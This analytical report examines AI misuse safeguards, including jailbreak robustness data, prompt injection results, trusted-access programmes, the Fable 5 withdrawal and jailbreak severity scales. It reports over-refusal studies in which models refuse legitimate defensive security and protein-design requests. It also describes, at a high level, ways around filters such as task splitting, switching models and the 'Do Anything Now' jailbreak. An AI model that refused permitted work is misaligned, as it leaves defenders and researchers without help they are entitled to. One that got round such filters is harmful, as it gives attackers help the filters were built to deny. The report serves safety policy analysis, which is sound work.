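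The jailbreak comparison needs more caution. The system card describes a fixed set of jailbreaks from automated attackers that had to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says that those models' lower scores on it are expected. If the cyber set was built the same way, some of the gap between 59% and 91.5% comes from the choice of attacks. OpenAI sensibly checked whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attackers. Half the fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI also used adaptive attackers quite different from those in training, and Astra did better than earlier models against them too.

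Astra is therefore probably a real improvement, but a refusal rate of 91.5% would not protect a model on its own. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. In the public service, each successful attempt must also get past the filters. OpenAI's overview refers to external jailbreak testing of Astra but does not give the number of expert hours a jailbreak took, the figure needed for a comparison with the institute's earlier results.

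Results for newer versions from other companies are mixed. A separate red-team study found that Claude Fable 5.1 had lost most of the robustness that Fable 5 had gained. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a ranking by a network security company, places Grok 4.7 third with a score of 93.31, just above Claude Opus 5 at 93.05. Fable 5.1 is seventh. Either xAI has greatly improved its safeguards since Grok 4.5, or F5's attacks are easier than FAR.AI's and no longer separate strong models from weak ones. The second- to sixth-place scores are within 2.3 points of each other, which fits the second explanation, but only repeating FAR.AI's test on Grok 4.7 would settle the question.

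### Chat and agents

FAR.AI tested models only in chat, while the most worrying cyber misuse involves agents that work through a long task. Length can help the defender. Suppose a task takes n turns, a filter lets each turn through with probability q, and one block ends the task. The chance of finishing is

q^n.

If q = 98% and n = 100, this is about 13%. A filter that catches only one harmful turn in fifty would reduce an 83% success rate to about 11%, close to the 10% that OpenAI measured in its first test of the best jailbreak on CyberGym. (The 100 turns are illustrative, and a real attacker could restart after a block.) OpenAI relies on this effect and worries less about jailbreaks that unlock a single step, because serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns and a new jailbreak for each would be very expensive.

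The argument fails against a jailbreak that works almost every time. If it works on 99.9% of turns, the attacker finishes a 100-turn task about 90% of the time. The institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 worked on long agent tasks, so the number of turns gave little protection against them. Claude Haiku 5.5's results on harmful coding requests suggest that a model's trained refusals may also be weaker when it acts as an agent.

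Agents also face prompt injection, or hidden instructions from outsiders. These results often appear beside jailbreak results and are easy to mistake for them. The security company Gray Swan AI tested Astra on 1,810 prompt injection attacks across coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test, which counts single attempts, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions, up from 96.23%. These are large improvements for people who let an agent read their email, but they don't show whether the agent would refuse a harmful request from its own user.

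### Why the weakest provider matters

An attacker refused by one company's model can try another's, and safeguards differ enough between companies to make this worthwhile. Davies says his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest model from some providers and about five hours for others, and FAR.AI's cost figures differ by more than a hundredfold.

Let u_i be the uplift that model i gives an attacker and c_i the cost of breaking it. An attacker with budget B gets

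U = max u_i, over all models with c_i ≤ B.

An attacker gets the most useful model he can afford to break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model offers 8 units of uplift and costs $20,000 to break, a weaker model offers 6 and costs $200, and a free open-weight model offers 5. An attacker with $1,000 gets 6. He still gets 6 if the first company makes its model ten times as expensive to break, but he gets 5 if the second company raises the cost of breaking its model to $20,000. The first company's improvement does matter for an attacker with $50,000, because it reduces his uplift from 8 to 6.

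FAR.AI says in its announcement that the security of the whole system depends greatly on the weakest frontier models that people can reach. This is right for attackers with small budgets, if the weakest model is capable enough for their purpose. A careful company's safeguards are still useful when its competitors are careless, because they deny attackers the extra help that only the better model can give, which may be the most dangerous part.

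The argument is also weaker for biology. All four companies' models resisted the random attacks there, so an attacker would gain less by switching. Switching is also risky, because each new set of attempts gives a company another chance to notice. But each company sees only the attempts on its own service unless the companies share what they find. An attacker can also use different models for different stages of the work, as OpenAI has observed, so that no single company sees the whole plan.

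FAR.AI proposes that every company meet its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily discovered version of the attacks in FAR.AI's collection can reliably produce usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend meeting it with several independent protections: monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of attacks. According to their results, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol met the standard in July 2026, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

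Such a minimum is modest because a company would only have to match protections its competitors already use. FAR.AI says the necessary methods are publicly known, but Timm and colleagues also attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Anthropic introduced its layered filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Agent in July. A company that starts now can copy the designs but must still adapt them to its own model. FAR.AI will also have to keep changing its attacks, or companies may train their models to resist only the attacks in its test.

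Even if every hosted model met the Minimal Standard, an attacker with little money could still get whatever help the best open-weight model can give. To prepare its test, FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to write many of the harmful requests. The same model then produced ten answers to each of the 360 requests, and Timm and colleagues used those that complied to define what a harmful answer should contain. They selected these answers for compliance and relevance to the request, not for accuracy, so the exercise does not measure uplift, but it does show that a non-profit could get an unguarded version of a recent model to produce harmful answers in bulk.

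## How can a safeguard separate attackers from defenders who ask for the same thing?

Suppose someone uploads the source code of a hospital's appointment system and asks a model to list the security flaws in the code. The request might come from a hospital engineer before a software update, a security firm working for the hospital, or a criminal who has stolen the code and plans to lock the hospital's files. All three could use the same words, and the correct answer would be the same list.

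Asking the user to explain doesn't help much, because the criminal can also claim to work for the hospital. Having the code proves little, since much important software is open source and anyone can download it. The three users differ in whether they have permission to test the hospital's systems and in what they will do with the list, but the request reveals neither.

### The missing context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an answer is harmful usually depends on how someone uses it, and that an attacker can hide the intended use from the model.

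Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful file or website. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the attacker never shows the model the harmful file or website. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about general laboratory work, and a propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later.

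Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for example, work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to find misuse more easily by reviewing accounts afterwards than by judging each request as it arrives, because a reviewer can see hundreds of requests together and sometimes the attack itself.

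They grant a few exceptions for content that is a problem however it is used. Sexual images of children are the clearest case, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model lacks the context to tell whether the person consented. They added that a developer may still reasonably refuse to make any nude images, since this burdens legitimate users far less than a refusal to write emails would. So by their own reasoning, refusing without the context is sometimes justified.

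Blocking can also make an attacker's work harder when the filter can't identify the attacker. A blocked user has to find a jailbreak, use a weaker model or divide the work into innocent-looking pieces, as GTG-1002 did. Anthropic defends Fable 5's filters on these grounds, saying that probably no model can ever be completely resistant to jailbreaks, but that its filters make successful ones take a lot of resources.

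This reply is compatible with most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They show that a filter can't block only the attackers, but whether it should block everyone depends on how much the defenders would lose. They also wrote when an AI system that could automate a whole attack was still hypothetical. An agent that breaks into a network has access to much more context than a model that writes one email, because it works directly with the target's systems and the stolen data.

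### Sorting tasks instead of people

A filter that can't identify the user can still sort requests by how much the task helps attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic uses this comparison to divide cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. In the table, an exploit is a program that uses a flaw to break into a system, and a penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
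|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
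| Benign | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, studying how malware works | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Prohibited tasks are much more useful to attackers than to defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as avoiding detection by security software, but it blocks them anyway because they can do so much damage. High-risk tasks are part of a security professional's daily work. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses of these tasks differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which Narayanan and Kapoor say a model doesn't know.

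The hospital request could belong to any of three categories. Repairing a flaw that somebody has already identified is benign, finding one that other tools could find is low-risk, and finding one that only the best models could find is high-risk. But nobody knows which kinds of flaw the code contains until the model has examined it. An input filter therefore has to classify the request without that information, and an output filter has to classify each flaw by how hard it was to find. The correct category also changes over time, because a flaw that only one model can find today may be easy for many models to find next year.

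Fable 5's wide safety margin overlaps with much of the low-risk category, so even a low-risk request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The classifier that Anthropic added after Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026 also blocked a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests.

Anthropic later relaxed these rules. Fable 5.1, released in September, can look for software flaws but still can't develop exploits for them. This change helps both the hospital's engineer and the criminal with the stolen code. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of that improvement came from allowing a task that the filter used to block, so the filter hasn't necessarily become that much better at telling attackers from defenders.

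### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests if attackers are rare. Imagine a service that receives 1,000,000 cybersecurity requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- malicious requests blocked: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- harmless requests blocked: 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980
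- total blocks: 20,970

The filter decides correctly 98% of the time, but only 990 of the 20,970 requests it blocks (4.7%) are malicious, or about one for every 20 harmless requests.

In general, if b is the share of requests that are malicious, t the share of those that the filter catches, and m the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, the malicious share of all blocks is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)m).

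Because malicious requests are so rare, the share of harmless requests blocked (m) has the greatest effect on the result. Raising the share of malicious requests caught (t) from 99% to 100% would catch only ten more. Lowering m from 2% to 0.1% would cut the number of harmless requests blocked from 19,980 to 999, and about half of all blocks would then stop a malicious request.

Blocking 20 harmless requests to stop one malicious request may still be worthwhile. Let H be the average harm that a block prevents when the request is malicious, and B the average benefit that it destroys when the request is harmless. The filter does more good than harm if

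990 × H > 19,980 × B,

so H must be at least about 20 times B. If blocking one request could prevent an attack on a hospital, H could easily be thousands of times B. But H is smaller than the full damage from the attack, because a blocked attacker may succeed with different wording or another company's model. And B can be large when the blocked user is a defender, since a flaw that the hospital's engineer fails to find may let an attacker in later.

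The 99% catch rate is also likely to fall when attackers adapt, while the number of harmless requests blocked stays the same. If attackers learn to get half their requests through, the filter stops 500 malicious requests and blocks 19,980 harmless ones, or about 40 for each malicious one.

### What refusals cost legitimate users

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models from 2024 refused requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. All 2,390 requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3. The models refused 43.8% of requests to make systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests to analyse logs.

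Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests (30.5% against 11.2%). Some of this gap may come from differences in the tasks requested rather than the words. A simple list of suspicious words predicted refusals poorly, while a classifier that used the meaning of the whole request did much better. This suggests that the models refused requests based on their overall resemblance to harmful ones.

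Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to treat claims of permission as a sign of a jailbreak. This is partly reasonable, because attackers make the same claims, but it means an honest defender cannot establish permission by stating it in the prompt.

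Campbell and colleagues also highlight a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of permission. Their other percentages imply that only about ten requests had both, so this figure is very uncertain. Their overall rate counts vague or unhelpful answers as refusals, and newer models may behave differently. The study is still useful because the students wrote the requests while under attack, when a refusal causes the longest delays. A person can reword a request after a refusal, but an automated defensive agent may fail.

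Biologists have a similar problem. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed mainly in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous organism such as the tuberculosis bacterium, or one from a tightly regulated organism or toxin. Designing something that binds to a toxin can be a step towards an antidote, so even the riskiest versions described plausible research. The models' refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

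A low refusal rate can mean good judgement or no safeguard at all. In a separate test, the models each answered 15 openly harmful prompts five times. Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5 and all four Claude models refused every time, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. To measure judgement on the main tasks, Weidener and colleagues calculated

J = share of riskiest prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

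Grok 4.20 had the highest J score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest targets. J measures whether a model distinguishes between targets, but not whether it is right to refuse. A model with a perfect score of 1 would still refuse every researcher working on an antidote to a regulated toxin.

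### Checking the person instead of the request

Trusted access gets the missing context from outside the conversation, by checking who a user is and what work they do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes this approach for cybersecurity. A developer, or another organisation acting for it, would check an applicant's legal status, its security practices, and the backgrounds of the people who would use the system. Access could expire unless the user renewed it, and the riskiest models might run only on secured terminals in controlled facilities.

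Anthropic's Project Glasswing began by giving its unreleased Claude Mythos model to a small group of large organisations, to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Nolan (2026) reported the launch on 7 April in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the project started with about 50 participants and added 150 in June, including power, water and healthcare companies.

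OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is open to individuals as well as organisations. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual cybersecurity filters, though these models can still refuse. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to perform better on specialised security work.

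OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests in an internal test of advanced cybersecurity tasks, including exploits and ways around login checks, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. The test measures how often a model responds to such requests, so the gap doesn't measure the difference in their capabilities. The two models were much closer on other tests, and Sol did better on one that involved finding and reporting flaws.

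With Daybreak Blue, Sol completed 2.0% of the requests, hardly more than with its filters on. The model's trained refusal therefore accounts for nearly all the blocking of these requests. Switching off the filters isn't enough to help a legitimate penetration tester, so OpenAI had to train a different model. That model rarely refuses requests for advanced attacks, so protection depends mainly on checks on the user and on monitoring.

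Defenders can gain a lot from access to more dangerous models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. Less dangerous models also help defenders. Greg Otto of CyberScoop, a security news site, reported in June that a scanning product based on the publicly available Opus 4.8 had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

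Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access in its October version:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
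| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also provide evidence, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for a flaw it recently found. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. No access level permits extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage or any request with a stated malicious intent.

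OpenAI also checks identity, and its help pages say that approval is not automatic. Reduced refusals are off by default, so Daybreak users have to turn them on.

Companies can use logs to look for misuse by verified users. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic says it keeps data from these models partly to catch misuse spread over several requests. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this kind of review to work better than judging requests one at a time. Anthropic's verification programme also requires data retention, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without having their data retained. If one of those users turns out to be an attacker, reviewers have much less to examine.

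Suppose that, in the earlier example, verified users send 60% of the harmless requests and 1% of the malicious ones, and no filter blocks them. The filter now screens only 399,600 harmless requests, so wrongful blocks fall by 60%, from 19,980 to 7,992. But the number of malicious requests that succeed doubles to about 20, because ten get through from verified users in addition to the roughly ten that the filter misses among the public. The ten from verified users may also be the most dangerous, because those users have the least restricted models.

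### How trusted access can fail

A thief who takes over a verified account also gets the trust its owner earned. The activist's campaign, for example, ran for a month on other customers' API keys. To guard against account theft, OpenAI requires individual members to log in with a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI announced the rule for 1 September 2026 and later gave existing users until 1 October. Anthropic makes verified organisations replace API keys at least every seven days, and plans to end the use of long-lived keys at the Defense level from 15 December. These rules make a stolen password or key much less useful, but they may not help if an attacker controls the defender's computer.

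Insiders are harder to stop, because an identity check shows who a person is but not what they intend to do. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved user has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing the model in a given year. An organisation with 75 users then has about a 7% chance of at least one case (1 − 0.999^75), and 200 such organisations could expect about 15 cases a year. The rate is invented, but the example shows why a large programme should expect some misuse even if nearly all its members are honest. Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher levels. It also asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but that confirmation is still only the organisation's own statement.

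Verification also excludes some people who need help. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee that AI-assisted attacks particularly threaten small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers may have ignored such targets before, but with automation, attacking them takes less effort. A small water company is unlikely to have its own penetration testers or the certificates that Anthropic requests from them. It can apply for Defense Access or hire a verified firm, though that firm needs separate approval to use the programme for clients.

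Foreign defenders face further obstacles. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert its access or force it to hand the access over. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but a foreign hospital cannot change its legal environment. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 in June, some US organisations got it back first, with the US government's approval. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access to the earlier Mythos model, so the programme was not purely American. But large institutions are much easier to vet than a small foreign company.

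A provider can include more defenders by giving them the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer can't instruct Mythos 5 to write an exploit. This may be all the help the hospital's engineer needs. But the list would also help the criminal with the stolen code, so the provider still has to establish whose code it is scanning.

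### Why biology is different

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these blocks by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

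Requests about biology are as ambiguous as those about cybersecurity. Vaccine makers sometimes have to grow the germ they want to prevent, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. The main difference is what defenders can do with an answer. The hospital's engineer can often repair a flaw within days, and the same repair can protect every other hospital that uses the software. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more from responsible reports of flaws than attackers do. But nobody can update people's immune systems in the same way. If someone learned how to make a virus spread more easily, an outbreak could begin long before anyone had developed, tested and distributed a vaccine.

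This comparison is only approximate, since organisations can leave software unpatched for years and vaccine research itself depends on dangerous knowledge, but it helps explain the wider margin. In the base-rate example, blocking was worthwhile if H was at least 20 times B. If a malicious biology request could contribute to an epidemic, H might be large enough to justify blocking thousands of harmless requests for each malicious one.

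How much a block prevents is less certain. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in laboratory work, although they may have helped with some steps. Newer models could help more, and the trial did not test experts.

Marshall and colleagues want developers to block a much narrower range of biology. They divide 542 test prompts into three sets. The 144 prompts on ordinary biology should always get an answer. Another 149 cover research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of virus engineering, and verified scientists should be able to get answers to them. The remaining 249 concern a tiny part of biology that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens.

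Developers are starting to offer verified access in biology too. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme does not loosen its biology filters, but *Expanding support for scientists* says the company has enrolled the first participants in a separate programme for life scientists, which it is developing with the US government. A single dishonest member could do far more damage in biology than in cybersecurity, so the same verification error is harder to accept. Marshall and colleagues recommend that, for their most dangerous set, models refuse even verified researchers, except specially vetted biosecurity experts who need to test what a model can still do.

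## How serious is one jailbreak, and who decides?

A developer that sorts requests and checks users still has to decide what to do when someone gets past the filters. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government intervened over one reported jailbreak, and the public lost access to the model for 19 days.

### The Fable 5 withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore what kept those abilities from the public.

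According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

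On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a government export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls to keep foreigners from frontier models.

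The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic verbally about a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to find flaws in a particular program. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners. The researchers had got the model to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. It also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

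### How strong was Anthropic's defence?

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If so, an attacker could have got everything in Amazon's report from an older model, without a jailbreak.

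This is a good argument about the answers in the report, but it is weaker about the technique that produced them. The technique might also have worked on a program with flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Suppose the report listed ten flaws, chosen at random from those the technique could reach, and weaker models found them all. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, up to 26% of the flaws within reach could still have been too hard for weaker models (0.74^10 ≈ 5%). Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and its other filters might have stopped Fable 5 from describing harder flaws. But to show this, a tester would have to try the technique on programs known to contain such flaws.

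Hindsight can also make this kind of comparison too favourable. A flaw is much easier to find for somebody who already knows which program contains it. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how much code it showed the weaker models or how many attempts they had.

Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5 list exploit development among the tasks to block, so the exploit code shows that its safeguards failed by its own standard in at least one case, even if the result was harmless. Anthropic calls the behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. In its 12 June statement, it mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", but it included the exploit in its 30 June account. The company wrote the first statement within hours of receiving the letter, so it may not yet have known everything in the report.

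Anthropic is the only source for most of the details, including the contents of the letter and of Amazon's report, the tests of weaker models, and the 99% figure. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced models, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the government had found inadequate two weeks earlier. WIRED reports that the administration cited national security, which confirms the reason only in general terms.

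### The case for a pause

A reasonable official could still have defended a quick suspension. On 12 June, the government had a report that the safeguards on an exceptionally capable model had failed, and the main assurance that the failure was minor came from the company selling the model. The government could lift a suspension later, but the damage from a successful attack on a hospital or a bank often can't be undone.

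Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance the technique unlocks the model's full abilities, and that attackers would then do $200 million of damage for each day the model stayed online. A pause prevents $10 million of expected damage a day (0.05 × $200 million), so it is worthwhile if a day without Fable 5 costs its users less than that. If a week of testing reduces the chance to 0.5%, the pause prevents only $1 million a day. The argument for suspending the model quickly therefore also supports ending the suspension once the tests are reassuring.

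The directive doesn't fit this defence very well. It restricted users by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept his access if Anthropic had been able to tell which users were American. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had a less restricted model. Both features would make more sense if officials were worried about foreign access to the model's abilities in general, and the jailbreak prompted them to act. This is an inference from the directive's scope, and the government may have had other evidence.

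### Should one narrow bypass be enough?

Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. The evidence supports this prediction. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found even universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so this standard wouldn't help a regulator decide which models to withdraw.

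However, this doesn't prove that Fable 5 was safe enough, because all of these models may be too dangerous to sell. Anthropic answers that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. If that estimate is right, it should persuade people who accept the existing risks, but not those who think they are already too high.

Withdrawing models only for universal jailbreaks would not solve the problem either. That rule would have removed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 from the market, and it does not account for what the jailbroken model can do. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of "Do Anything Now", text that people could add to almost any request to make the original ChatGPT answer it. This universal jailbreak worked on a far less capable model than Fable 5. Conversely, a narrow jailbreak could reveal an unknown flaw in software that runs on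 millions of computers.

A better standard would be based on what the jailbreak lets attackers do that they could not do before, whether they have it or could easily get it, and whether anything less drastic than withdrawal would stop them. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon finding would not have justified a withdrawal under this standard, because older models could do the same work, Anthropic knew of no disclosed jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, and a new classifier could block the technique. Until the classifier was ready, Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5 available for other work.

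The answer could change if Anthropic had its facts wrong on the first point. A jailbreak that let thousands of people find flaws no other tool can find would justify taking a model offline for a few days, even if the jailbreak worked for no other task.

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. When WIRED reported on the dispute, the federal government had no specific safety requirements for AI models, and the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to delay recent releases. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do. Classified measurements may help officials, but a company's customers and outside researchers can't check them.

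### Anthropic's severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity that it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws and decide which to repair first. It calls the proposal significant because leading AI companies have reached a conclusion that people who manage software flaws reached years ago.

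The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
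- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on only a single flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

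A jailbreak adds less to an attacker's capabilities when the model's answers are unreliable. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, an attacker who was relying on the model for expert judgement still needs that judgement to find the three.

Adding the scores may look arbitrary, but there is a way to make sense of it. Suppose the danger of a jailbreak is roughly

G × B × E × A,

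where G is the capability gain, B the breadth, E the ease of weaponisation and A the number of attackers who can get the technique. The logarithm of this product is

log G + log B + log E + log A.

If each extra point represents a several-fold increase in one factor, adding points amounts to multiplying the factors. Anthropic doesn't give this derivation, but it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" and says each level is several times more serious than the one below.

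The derivation also explains why Anthropic stops scoring and assigns CJS-0 when the capability gain, G, is 0. A G of zero makes the product zero, however easy or widespread the jailbreak is. But a sum can be large even when one term is zero, so without this rule, a well-known, effortless jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could get a high total.

The total gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, if several findings are worse in combination, or if one answer is very dangerous.

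### Log4Shell at two dates

A jailbreak's rating depends on when it happens. Log4Shell was a flaw that let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that found it in December 2021 has a high capability gain, but one that finds it today gets CJS-0, even though the model's answer is essentially the same.

The example also shows why reviewers need the power to raise a score. A jailbreak that could find only the Log4Shell flaw would score 0 for breadth, which would lower its total. Yet that one flaw threatened a large part of the internet in December 2021. Anthropic gives almost exactly this situation, a new critical flaw in widely deployed software, as a reason to raise the level.

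### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that it closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company helped write the framework. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings until then.

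| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large boost to experts | 3: abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Effect of zero capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | Ordinary policies and security ratings apply |
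| Role of capability gain above zero | One of four scores in the sum | Floor and ceiling for the other scores |
| Final result | CJS-0 to CJS-4, which reviewers may raise | Low to critical |

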